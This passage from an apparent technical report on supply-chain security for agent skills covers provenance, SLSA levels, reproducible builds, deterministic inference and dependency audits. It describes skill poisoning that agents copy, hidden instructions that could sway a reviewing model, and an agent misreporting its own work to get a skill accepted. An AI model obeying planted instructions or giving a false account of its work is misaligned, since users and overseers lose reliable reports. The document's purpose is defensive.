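The September case involved dforge-mcp, an MCP server package for agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports the security company CloudSEK's findings. Somebody used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release workflow to publish unattended, and released a version with a hidden loader. That version was the latest one for about 36 minutes. The loader ran only when a user started the server, so checking for suspicious behaviour during installation would not have detected it. CloudSEK's conclusion that "provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest" applies to all these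 cases.

| Attack | What was unusual in the build record | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Nothing | A Level 3 build service |
| Red Hat | A temporary branch | A rule that accepts only the main branch |
| AsyncAPI | Unauthorised commits | Proof that a second person reviewed each commit |
| dforge-mcp | The attacker's own commit | Proof that a second person reviewed each commit |

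Level 3 would have done little in the last two cases, because the build service would have faithfully built the attacker's code.

Npm has added staged publishing, which could help with all four. It holds a new version until a maintainer approves it in a separate login step (InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026)). An attacker who controls the release job then also has to get the version approved. The option is voluntary, and it would be useless at Alpha if the author agent could complete the approval step itself.

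### Records of how the source changed

SLSA's Source Track covers the history of a commit before the build. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires an unbroken history and a signed record of who made each change and when. At Level 3, the system that hosts the code enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

If npm or its users had required Level 4, the AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp commits would probably have failed the check. An attacker with enough access could first turn off the review rule, but the specification requires evidence that each rule applied continuously. After a lapse, the period of continuous enforcement restarts from a later commit, which gives consumers a reason to look more closely.

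Level 4 makes an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, which an organisation may allow to merge changes without review. If AsyncAPI had given its bot that exception, the malicious commits would have passed. Alpha might want to list its author agent as a trusted robot too. The specification requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, but it doesn't mention the text that the robot reads, so an agent with secure code can still follow a planted skill.

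Without the exception, Level 4 counts only people, so two people would have to review a skill that Alpha's agent uploaded. If an employee uploaded the agent's work under her own name, she would count as one of the two, which gives Alpha a small incentive to hide what the agent did.

### One signed result for many records

Invoice-reader might eventually come with a build record, a source record, test results and a review, and so might its two PyPI packages. The SLSA project acknowledges that few organisations can verify all of this for everything they use. It therefore defines a verification summary, a single result that a trusted verifier signs after checking the records against a policy.

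In a worked example from SLSA (2025), a summary of the check on one commit of a Sigstore library lists the commit's hash, the verifier, the policy, the time of the check, the result ("PASSED") and the level reached (Source Level 3). A summary can also list the levels of a package's dependencies.

Beta would need to read the policy at least once, since passing a weak policy proves little. It should also check the summary's date, because a summary from May can't reflect the discovery of a planted skill in June. In that case, Beta needs the verifier to run the check again.

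### What to record about an agent's work

Today's formats record little about AI authorship. A skill's header has no standard field for it. Git stores an author's name with each commit, but anyone can enter any name, and the malicious Red Hat commits carried a real engineer's name. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message crediting the model as co-author, but that line is just as easy to forge or delete. The SLSA project's post about TanStack ends with a note that Claude helped write it, but the note doesn't include the model's version or identify which parts Claude wrote.

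The Source Track leaves the format of its detailed records to each hosting system. It also lets an organisation add its own properties to a summary, as long as their names begin with "ORG_SOURCE_". Alpha could use one to show that it enforces a rule on agent-written code, but Beta would have to ask Alpha what the property meant.

In-toto's format could hold a fuller record without changes, because anyone can define a new predicate type. The table lists the fields that would be most useful to Beta.

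| Field | What to record | How Beta could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the finished folder | Match the record to its own copy |
| Operator | Alpha's name and the permanent ID of its account | Know who is responsible |
| Model and runtime | Exact versions, and a hash of the standing instructions | Find other skills made with a faulty setup |
| Task | The request that led to the skill | Judge whether the skill suits Beta's data |
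| Material read | Hash of every skill, file and web page that entered the model's context | Trace copied code to its origin |
| Tests | Hashes of the tests, who wrote them, and the results | Repeat them and look for gaps |
| Reviewer | Who reviewed the skill, and the hash of the version they saw | Check that the review was independent and covers this version |

The operator field needs a permanent ID because names can change hands. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) describes a flaw that the company Bloom Security found in npm. Npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of permanent ID, which exposed more than 1,500 packages. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after it was reported.

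The task field would have helped with the privacy tool in Shao and colleagues' study because a reader could have seen that the agent wrote the tool for customer records, not medical ones.

The list of material read matters most because, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, agents copied harmful code from planted skills into new ones with different names. The list must also cover earlier generations of skills. If invoice-reader borrowed from a table extractor that had borrowed from a planted skill, Beta needs the extractor's record as well.

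Such a list would raise many false alarms, because the agents in those experiments often read a planted skill without copying its harmful code. Beta should therefore inspect a skill that matches instead of rejecting it automatically.

SLSA's rules for listing dependencies are too weak for agent skills. Even at Level 3, a build service only has to list them on a best-effort basis. A skill's provenance record would need a complete list, because a single missing entry could be a skill that an attacker planted.

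### The runtime as witness

If Alpha's agent filled in these fields, Beta would have only the agent's own account, and a signature would prove only where that account came from. A careless agent might omit a page it had read, a planted skill could instruct the agent to leave that skill off the list, and a misaligned agent could describe its work in whatever way got the skill accepted. Even Anthropic at first took Claude Mythos 5's account of the PyPI incident at face value.

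Level 3 solves the same problem for builds, and its solution carries over if Alpha treats the writing session as a build. The author agent is the tenant, since it decides what happens during the session. The runtime is the control plane. The task and the model version are the build's parameters, and the skills that the agent reads are its dependencies. Level 3 then translates into four rules:

1. The runtime records each piece of material when it passes it to the model, and hashes the finished folder itself.
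2. The runtime signs the record with a key that the agent's commands can't reach.
3. If the record includes something the agent wrote, such as a description of the skill, the runtime labels it as the agent's statement.
4. One session can't change another session's record or pass files to a later session unrecorded.

The second rule is difficult to follow on an ordinary computer. An agent that can run any command with its runtime's permissions can probably read the runtime's files, including a signing key. The TanStack attacker exploited a similar setup, where code inside the release job could access the job's identity. Alpha should therefore put the signer on a separate machine that receives each event as it happens and does not allow deletions. SLSA already excludes builds on a person's own workstation from Level 2, and a skill that an agent wrote on an employee's laptop should be treated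 the same way.

The fourth rule departs from SLSA, whose Level 3 allows a cache to speed up a build but not to change its output. An agent's skill library is meant to change the output, by helping the agent write better skills after reading earlier ones. The library is also a route for contamination, much like TanStack's cache. Alpha can't isolate sessions completely without giving up the library, but the runtime can record every library skill it loads as an input.

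The runtime can't record some facts about how a skill was made. It can record which model it requested, but if another company runs the model, only that company can confirm which model answered. It can also record what the agent read, but not which parts influenced the result. A reviewer has to sign a separate attestation with a separate key, because otherwise the runtime would be attesting to a review it hadn't done.

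Alpha controls the runtime, so a dishonest Alpha could still forge the whole record. SLSA has the same limit and explicitly doesn't cover organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. If Alpha's agent ran on a third party's service, the third party could sign the record, which would make it harder for Alpha to lie. Beta could then examine a few such services closely and check their records automatically, which is how SLSA recommends treating build services.

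### Privacy, storage and harmful skills with true records

Alpha may not want to publish the task, because the request for invoice-reader might include a real invoice, a supplier's name or details of how Alpha pays its bills. Public signing logs are also designed to be permanent. The attestation for the malicious dforge-mcp release was still in Sigstore's log after the release was withdrawn, and a customer's name would be just as hard to remove.

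Alpha could publish a hash of the request instead. A plain hash of a short request isn't safe, because a competitor can hash likely guesses until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, and Alpha can later reveal both the value and the text to an auditor. But Beta would learn nothing about the task from the hash, so it would lose the benefit of that field.

A verification summary is a better compromise. An auditor both companies trust reads the full record in private and signs the result. An early SLSA description of the format lists confidentiality as one of its purposes, for instance when a publisher can't legally name a supplier. Beta has to rely on the auditor's judgement, but that is probably better than receiving a record with most of its fields blank.

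Storage is a weaker objection. Suppose a record lists 50 pieces of material at 200 bytes each, or 10 kilobytes. Records for all 546,000 skills that SkillsMP had collected by March would take up about 5.5 gigabytes. Full transcripts of 200,000 tokens each would need roughly 440 gigabytes, which still fits on one ordinary disk. Alpha would also have to keep copies of the web pages its agent read, since a hash can't be used to recover a page that has changed. The time people and programs spend checking the records is a larger burden than storage.

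A true record can describe a harmful skill, so Beta still has to examine what the skill does. The record becomes more useful after somebody finds a problem. In Wu and colleagues' test, a list of known bad names was useless. If a trustworthy runtime had recorded what the agent read, searching the records for the planted skills' hashes and tracing them through each generation should have found every copy. Beta could run the same search months after installing invoice-reader if it had kept the record.

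## Reproducible builds and code written by a model

A provenance record for invoice-reader names the commit that the ZIP file came from, but Beta has to trust the build service to have recorded it correctly. With a reproducible build, Beta or anyone else can repeat the packaging and check that the result is the same. This works whether an agent or a person wrote the source code. It doesn't involve asking the model to write the skill again, which would usually produce different code.

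### What a matching rebuild proves

The standard definition, in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, requires the rebuilt output to match the original bit for bit. In practice, people compare hashes. A match is strong evidence that the package came from that source and that nobody added anything between source and package, but it is not evidence that the source is safe. As Levsen (2026) points out in *reproduce.debian.net*, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure.

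Suppose Beta downloads Alpha's commit, compresses the folder and hashes the ZIP file. The hash will probably differ from Alpha's even if the files are identical, because a ZIP file stores modification times and the compression program may add the files in a different order. Alpha can prevent this by giving every file the date of the commit and sorting the files by name. Beta can also avoid the problem by hashing the unpacked files instead.

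Larger programs have more ways to differ between builds. Levsen, who has worked on reproducibility in the Linux distribution Debian since 2014, lists timestamps first among the causes, followed by the path of the build folder. A computer's language settings can change how it sorts files, and some builds vary with the number of processor cores. Unpinned inputs are a bigger problem, since a build that fetches the latest version of a library can give a different result next week.

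Debian has shown that sustained work on reproducible builds gets results. By May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in its upcoming release. That month, according to *bits from the release team* (2026), Debian's software began holding back new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible.

Projects that haven't made this effort do much worse. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) studied 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, a recipe for a container (a packaged environment for running software). Only 56% of them produced a working container image, and 2.7% of those, about 30 repositories, produced an identical image when rebuilt. Changing the build infrastructure's settings raised that share to about 21%. Most of the remaining differences came from developers' choices, such as leaving caches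 and logs in the image or not specifying exact versions.

### Rebuilders

A rebuild is most useful when someone other than the publisher does it. Debian's rebuilds use rebuilderd, a program that watches a distribution's official packages and tries to recreate each one. Levsen counts five or six installations that do this for Debian and asks others to set up more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" If several rebuilders on separate machines get the same hash as the publisher, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising all of them in the same way. If one gets a different hash, someone has to find out why, and the cause is often only a timestamp.

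Google's OSS Rebuild does similar work for public package registries, including PyPI. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes a program that works out a likely build recipe for a published package, runs it, and compares the result with the registry's copy after removing harmless differences, such as those caused by compression. If the two match, Google publishes the recipe and a signed provenance record that meets SLSA Level 3, without requiring any work from the package's author.

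Beta could therefore get good provenance for invoice-reader's two PyPI packages even if their authors never published any. But Google's *OSS Rebuild* page says the service covers only the most popular packages. A missing record could mean that a package contains code absent from its public repository, is hard to rebuild, or has few users.

SLSA recommends rebuilders as a complement to provenance because they don't share the publisher's build system. In the TanStack attack, the poisoned cache would not have reached a rebuilder, so a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages. A rebuilder would not have caught the AsyncAPI attack, because it would have built from the malicious commits and reproduced the malware exactly.

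The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux, also passed this check. An attacker who had taken over the project hid part of the backdoor in its source code and put the trigger only in the source archive that Debian built from. In a 2026 talk, Suozzo noted that the compromised package was fully reproducible. His team now also records what each build does, including the files it reads and the addresses it contacts. The xz build had started reading a test file even though tests were turned off, which earlier versions had never done.

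### Running the prompt again

None of this depends on who wrote the source. Once Alpha's agent has saved SKILL.md, the script and the reference file, packaging them is as repeatable as packaging a person's work. For several reasons, though, Beta usually can't check the skill by giving the same model the same request and comparing the output.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the program running it normally picks at random among the likely ones. This random choice, called sampling, is enough to produce different code on each run. An operator can turn it off by setting a value called temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the top-scoring token. Not every service allows this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had no temperature setting for users.

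Even at temperature zero, the scores themselves can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Beta's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". An agent writing a skill produces thousands of tokens, and a single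 early difference can lead it to choose a different library.

An agent's session also has inputs besides the prompt. Alpha's agent read web pages and skills from its library, and any of them may have changed since. The model may no longer be available, because companies retire old models and rarely release the weights of their commercial ones.

### How close deterministic inference has come

Engineers can remove the batch effect. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so users can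 repeat a run without giving up sampling.

Serving many users this way is harder. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic output could force every other request in the batch through the slower calculations, cutting throughput by 56%. It gives this kind of slowdown as the reason the technique had been used mostly for debugging and verification. Later methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026), for example, reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the earlier approach, with the same output every time.

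These modes are also less dependable than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if the same model, setup, prompt and sampling state produce scores that are identical to the last bit. The team tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, while varying how the server batched, split and cached the text. On a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every test. On a Gemma model, all four failed some tests in every category. A tiny difference in scores doesn't always change the chosen token, so the output text may have differed less often. The team's own engine, which they backed with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes.

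So Beta could in principle replay Alpha's session if Alpha had used an open-weight model, recorded everything the model read, and kept the same software and type of chip. With a commercial model, only the company that runs it could replay the session.

### Why the saved source has to be the reference

A successful replay would confirm part of Alpha's provenance record. If the named model, given the recorded material, produces exactly the files in invoice-reader, then nobody edited them afterwards and blamed the agent. That could be useful in a dispute. It would not make the skill any safer, because a replay would repeat any mistakes the agent had made, such as copying harmful code from a planted skill.

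A model often repeats the same flaws even when it writes different code. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model it tested had a characteristic set of weaknesses that recurred in unrelated kinds of programs. For the coding model Composer, nearly half of these weaknesses persisted when the researchers reworded the request. Beta could regenerate invoice-reader ten times, get ten different scripts, and find the same missing check in most of them.

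A mismatch between two runs of a model is also uninformative, because runs normally differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A mismatch in a rebuild from saved source, by contrast, is a reason to investigate. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had Claude Code carry out the same 50 programming tasks three times in each of four languages. It never named the same set of outside packages in all three runs of a task. In Python, any two runs had on average only about 11% of their packages in common. Vangala and Malik observe that each new version in effect has its own supply chain. A review of one version therefore doesn't carry over to the next.

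Alpha should therefore save the files as its agent wrote them and treat them as the source. Reviewers read those files, and signatures and rebuilds refer to them. If Alpha asks the agent to regenerate the skill, even with the same prompt, the result is a new release that needs a new review.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a weakness of saved source code in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Most compilers were themselves compiled, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler.

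Thompson showed how to exploit this by altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He then made it recognise its own source code and add both tricks to any new compiler it built. After that, he could delete the tricks from the source, and anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Every new copy of the compiler would still pass on the attack. Ordinary rebuilders wouldn't notice either, because they would use the same compiler and get the same compromised result.

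Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a test that uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, and suppose that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles its own source:

1. Compile A's source with an independent compiler, T. Call the result X.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

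X won't look like A, because T translates code differently. But X should behave as A's source specifies, so it should compile that source to the same bytes as an untampered A would. If Y and A match, A contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless T carries the same hidden attack. T can be slow or have unrelated flaws, which makes a suitable one easier to find. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a new option from Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, a small C compiler that can be built from readable source with any standard Unix command shell.

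For Beta, this matters mainly for the software underneath a skill, such as the Python interpreter and any compiled parts of the two PyPI packages. The text of invoice-reader can't hide code this way because Beta can read everything the author agent wrote. The problem still resembles the one in Wu and colleagues' infected skill libraries, where harmful code remained after the planted skills it came from were gone, though those copies were in plain view.

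### A second model is not a second compiler

Wheeler's test suggests checking an agent's work with a model from another company. That model could write its own invoice reader from the same task or review the one that Alpha's agent wrote.

A compiler's source determines what the compiler must do, so two build routes free of tampering produce the same bytes. Independently written scripts can't be checked against each other bit by bit, because a request for an invoice reader leaves thousands of choices open. When Vangala and Malik gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, pairs of agents named entirely different packages in about half of the cases. Beta would have to compare behaviour instead, for example by running both scripts on 1,000 invoices and examining every disagreement. This would catch many wrong totals, but it would miss a script that returned the correct total and also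 sent the invoice elsewhere, unless Beta was watching for that too.

The comparison also misses any mistake that both models make. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools, and only three of the vulnerabilities it found were unique to one model. For example, every program for watching folders could be made to operate outside the folder it was supposed to watch. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) considers shared training data, including much of the same insecure code, the most plausible reason for such overlap. But the evidence that each model has characteristic weaknesses suggests the overlap is only partial. Models may share the common kinds of flaw but differ in how often they produce each one, in which case a second model helps to some extent.

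A second reviewing model adds little if it misses mostly the same flaws as the first. Suppose each model misses 20% of flaws. If their errors were independent, only 4% of flaws would get past both. If the second model missed three-quarters of the flaws the first missed, 15% would.

A second model is more valuable against contamination. If a planted skill misled Alpha's agent, a reviewer at Beta that has never read that skill won't have been misled by it. Wheeler's method similarly requires only that the second compiler be free of the same attack. Unlike a compiler, however, a reviewing model may follow instructions in the text it processes, so a hidden instruction in SKILL.md could cause it to report that everything is fine. Beta should use a reviewer from a different developer and still treat its approval as one piece of evidence, alongside ordinary scanners and tests.

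### When there is nothing to build

Invoice-reader runs as written, so reproducing its ZIP file verifies very little. The installed environment, which includes the version of Python, the two packages, their dependencies, and the operating system's libraries, varies between Alpha's machine and Beta's. A script that Alpha tested carefully may therefore run on different code at Beta.

Agents often describe this environment badly. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents for 300 complete projects and tried to run each project on a clean machine with only the packages that project declared. Without fixes, 68.3% ran. Missing packages caused about a tenth of the failures, and faulty code, such as wrong file paths, caused most of the rest.

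Vangala and Malik's 2026 study repeated the exercise with new tasks and newer agents. The table shows the share of projects that ran on the first attempt, for combinations with figures from both years.

| Agent and language | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Python | 80% | 86% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 60% | 96% |
| Claude Code, Java | 80% | 18% |
| Codex, Python | 88% | 88% |
| Codex, JavaScript | 54% | 88% |
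| Gemini, Python | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini, JavaScript | 71% | 84% |

The two years' tasks differed, and the later prompts required exact versions of every direct and indirect package, which gives an agent more chances to name one that doesn't work. Gemini's fall from 100% to 32% in Python is therefore very unlikely to mean that the model became worse at the language. Neither year's figures are much use for predicting whether a particular skill will run at Beta, so Beta has to try it.

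When the researchers fed the error messages back to the agents, between 94% and 100% of the projects eventually ran, usually after one to three rounds. Such repairs are convenient for a developer but risky for Beta. If invoice-reader fails because a package is missing, Beta's agent may install any package that seems to fit, and the skill will then run in an environment that nobody reviewed. Beta's runtime should block these repairs outside a test machine and treat a repaired environment as a new version.

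A project that runs can still have an incomplete dependency list. In Python, the agents declared on average 71% of the packages that their programs loaded, even though the prompt had asked for all of them. In JavaScript, they left out about 62% of the packages that ran, and roughly half of those they did declare never ran. The 2025 study reported a much larger gap, with 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as in the declaration, but for JavaScript and Java it counted every package the installer fetched, whether or not the program used it. The later study counted installed and loaded packages separately and found that installation roughly doubled the declared list in Python and multiplied it by 11 in JavaScript.

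Alpha could solve much of this by testing invoice-reader on a clean machine and recording the exact version and hash of every installed package in a lockfile. It could also ship a finished container image, which Beta can pin by its hash. Sending only the Dockerfile would be much less reliable, because few of the images in Solarin's sample came out the same twice. But a finished image is harder to inspect than a short script, and Beta would have to trust whoever built it. A reasonable compromise is for Beta to build its own environment from Alpha's lockfile and compare the installed packages one by one, ignoring logs and timestamps.

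*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) proposes that agent registries require a signed statement of reproducibility with every entry. For skills, the statement would need to specify what was reproduced, because "Invoice-reader is reproducible" could mean that the ZIP file matches the commit, that the environment installs identically, or that the model gave the same answer twice.

Even a complete package list can miss files, because some packages download more while they install. Suozzo showed an npm package whose installer fetched a program from GitHub to suit the user's machine. The package's own attestation would not cover that program. Beta can catch such downloads by recording all network traffic during a trial installation. It can then keep the resulting environment and its hash, and run the skill there without access to an installer.

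## Dependency audits and bills of materials

Invoice-reader depends on things outside its folder, and a flaw in any of them can harm Beta even if Alpha's own files are perfect. Engineers have good tools for auditing code packages and listing them in a software bill of materials (SBOM), but a skill can also depend on things that these tools don't cover.

### What a skill can depend on

In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to identify a skill's dependencies from its header, instructions and scripts. They ran it on 1.43 million skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026. About 37% had external dependencies: 22% used a service such as an MCP server, 15% a code package and 9% another skill. Only 1.4% had a header field that could list these dependencies.

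| Dependency | Example | Would an ordinary package auditor find it? | How Beta can fix the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code package | The two PyPI libraries | Usually, if a standard dependency file lists it | Exact version and hash |
| Another skill | A skill that turns scanned pages into text | No | Hash of the skill's folder |
| MCP server or other service | A currency converter | No | It can't, but it can record the address, the owner and the tool descriptions |
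| Web address | A page that explains field labels | No | Saved copy, or a hash of the expected file |
| Model | The model that Alpha tested the skill with | No | Exact model version, and a new test after any change |

The model belongs on the list because SKILL.md contains instructions for a model, and another model may follow them differently. If Beta's agent runs a different model from Alpha's, Alpha's test results are weaker evidence of how the skill will behave for Beta.

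Jia and colleagues tested five widely used SBOM generators on 500 skills in which two researchers had marked every dependency, 1,586 in all. The generators found between 39% and 66% of the code packages and none of the skills or services that the tested skills depend on. Between 40% and 67% of the packages they listed weren't real dependencies. These generators look for standard files such as requirements.txt, while a skill may put its install command in the middle of a paragraph. The team's own program found 98% of all the dependencies, and 92% of its entries were correct. The same team built the program and the test, so the program may do somewhat worse on skills that other people choose.

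A skill can also bring in packages through other skills. The skill windows-95-web-designer lists no packages and only three other skills, but those three lead to 1,754 packages. That is an extreme case, since the median skill with dependencies has only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. Across the whole collection, about 72% of the cases in which a skill needed an npm package came through another skill, as did 73% of those for PyPI. Agents may install fewer packages than this suggests, because the program counts optional dependencies and sometimes has to work out which skill a name refers to. About 59% of skills share their name with at least one other.

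Harmful skills can also arrive through dependencies. The team found 194 skills connected to one that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, 26 of them only through a dependency. The paper's text describes these 26 as 13.4% of skills, but they are 13.4% of the 194. Copies of one reported skill, clawhub1, were still in a GitHub repository, where other skills could depend on them.

### From a search to a lockfile

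To audit invoice-reader, the auditor first reads the header, the instructions, the comments at the top of the script and the script's import lines, and lists every package, skill, service and web address that invoice-reader needs. A Python library can have a different name in code than on PyPI. A script that contains "import yaml", for example, needs the package PyYAML. An auditor that installs whatever package matches the import name may therefore install a stranger's code.

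The next step is to choose versions. Suppose invoice-reader's two packages are example-pdf and example-dates, and both need a third, example-fonts. If example-pdf needs version 1.5 or later and example-dates needs anything below 2.0, version 1.8 satisfies both. With hundreds of parts, this becomes a hard puzzle. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes a tool named SkillFortify that solves it for skills. The tool creates a yes-or-no variable for every version of every skill, where "yes" means "install this", and looks for a set of answers that obeys these rules:

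- It installs at most one version of each skill.
- If it installs a skill, it also installs an acceptable version of everything that skill needs.
- It never installs two versions that conflict.
- It installs nothing that needs more access than the operator allows.

Ordinary package installers lack the last rule. If version 1.1.0 of invoice-reader needed network access and Beta's limit excluded it, the solver would reject that version and fall back on 1.0.0. If no combination works, the solver proves it and reports which rules conflict. It handled artificial collections of 1,000 skills in about 27 milliseconds. Real collections may be harder to handle because SkillFortify expects dependencies to run in one direction, but Jia and colleagues found loops, in which skills refer back to each other, in 30% of the skills with dependencies. One suite has 140 Bitcoin skills that all refer to one another.

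The auditor then writes the exact version, source and hash of every part, including the indirect ones, into a lockfile, and the installer rejects anything else. A lockfile would have stopped the halo4 attack that SafeDep described, because the next run would have installed the same harmless release. Skills have no standard lockfile yet. SkillFortify and Vercel's skills tool each write a lockfile, although according to a bug report, the Vercel tool's install command loses part of the path to a skill's source.

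With exact versions, the auditor can look up each one in a vulnerability database such as OSV, which records both flawed and deliberately malicious packages. This works well for PyPI and npm, and some MCP servers have entries too. For skills, Beta would have to rely on lists that security companies publish, and should match skills to the entries by folder hash because skill names are unreliable.

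An auditor also needs a connection to the registries. SkillFortify's scanner works only from local files, and a skill's own files don't show that two packages share a name. Bhardwaj reports that the scanner caught four of eight lookalike names and none of eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one.

### How long to wait before installing a new release

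Vulnerability databases can't list an attack that nobody has noticed, so many teams also wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept Beta from installing the short-lived malicious releases of TanStack and dforge-mcp.

Even if everyone waits to install new releases, attacks can still be discovered, because security companies scan releases as they appear. Outside researchers of this kind caught the TanStack attack. Waiting does little against an attack that stays hidden for longer than the wait. It also delays security fixes, which is a problem because agents already tend to use old versions.

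*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two coding agents on 60 programming tasks and checked whether the versions they chose allowed the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both agents chose an outdated version every time for GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in automated workflows. Without that category, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent chose an outdated PyPI package in any run, mostly because they used an install command that looks up the latest release instead of typing a version from memory. Alpha's agent would therefore probably pick current versions for read_invoice.py, but it could still put outdated steps in release.yml, the workflow that publishes the skill.

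The team's remedy, also called YUL, is a program that checks each dependency against its registry before the agent can save it. If the version is old or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to fix. With YUL, the agents switched to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs in which they had first chosen an outdated one.

That rule conflicts with waiting before adopting a new release. During the TanStack attack, YUL would have steered agents towards the malicious versions, because they were briefly the latest. YUL also accepts open-ended requirements such as "version 2 or later", the same weakness that the halo4 attack exploited. Beta could instead take the newest release that is at least three days old and put its hash in the lockfile. It could skip the wait when a release fixes a known flaw that affects Beta.

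### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes generate install commands for packages that don't exist. These commands fail harmlessly until somebody registers the package name. An attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in their answers, and publish malware under those names, a trick known as slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented packages in 576,000 pieces of generated code. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%, producing 205,474 different invented names in total. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, which invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, so the best open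 models may have caught up, but the commercial rate has hardly changed. In Python, the language of read_invoice.py, between 4% and 6% of answers contained at least one invented package.

The models Churilov tested answered from memory, without tools, and the labs have since released newer ones. An agent that installs packages as it works finds out at once if a name doesn't exist. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the package installs without an error.

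So far, attackers seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months later and found 25 of them registered, at least one with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers. At least 23 more names had already hosted malware that the registries later removed, and the models still suggested them. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

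Churilov also accidentally published his list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. Attackers didn't visibly exploit the list. Strangers registered the published names no more often than comparable unpublished ones. The groups were small, though, so the comparison could have detected only a jump in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

A package name that a language model invents while writing a skill can keep spreading through copies of the skill long after the model is gone. In October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two told agents to run a package named react-codeshift, which didn't exist. The model seems to have combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who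 works for the security company Aikido, traced the name to 237 repositories through copies of those skills, including a Japanese translation. He registered the name in January 2026 with a harmless placeholder.

After a first-day burst from automated scanners, the placeholder kept getting one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, although download counts don't show who or what is downloading. An ordinary auditor could easily have missed the problem because the name appeared in a command in the instructions, not in a dependency file. Now that Eriksen has registered the name, a check that the package exists would pass. Beta should also look at how old a package is, who publishes it and whether its source repository is real.

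Agents invent the names of skills as well. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked 12 combinations of models and agents to recommend skills for 15,000 tasks, then searched the registries and GitHub for every name. On average, about 36% of the distinct names from plain models and 37% from agents didn't exist, with individual rates from 6.5% to 62%. Each name counts once, however often it came up, so these figures don't measure how likely a given recommendation is to be false. Most of the models were also older than the skill format. Giving those models web search didn't solve the problem. A search for "file-system-operations" finds many pages because the phrase is common, but none of them shows that a skill has that name.

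Some of the invented names were predictable enough to be useful to an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common one about 80% of the time. Asking a model to check its own suggestions was no more accurate than chance. Having it look up real skills first cut the rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best-protected agent named the right skill only about one time in six. For Beta, no recommendation is much better than an attacker's skill.

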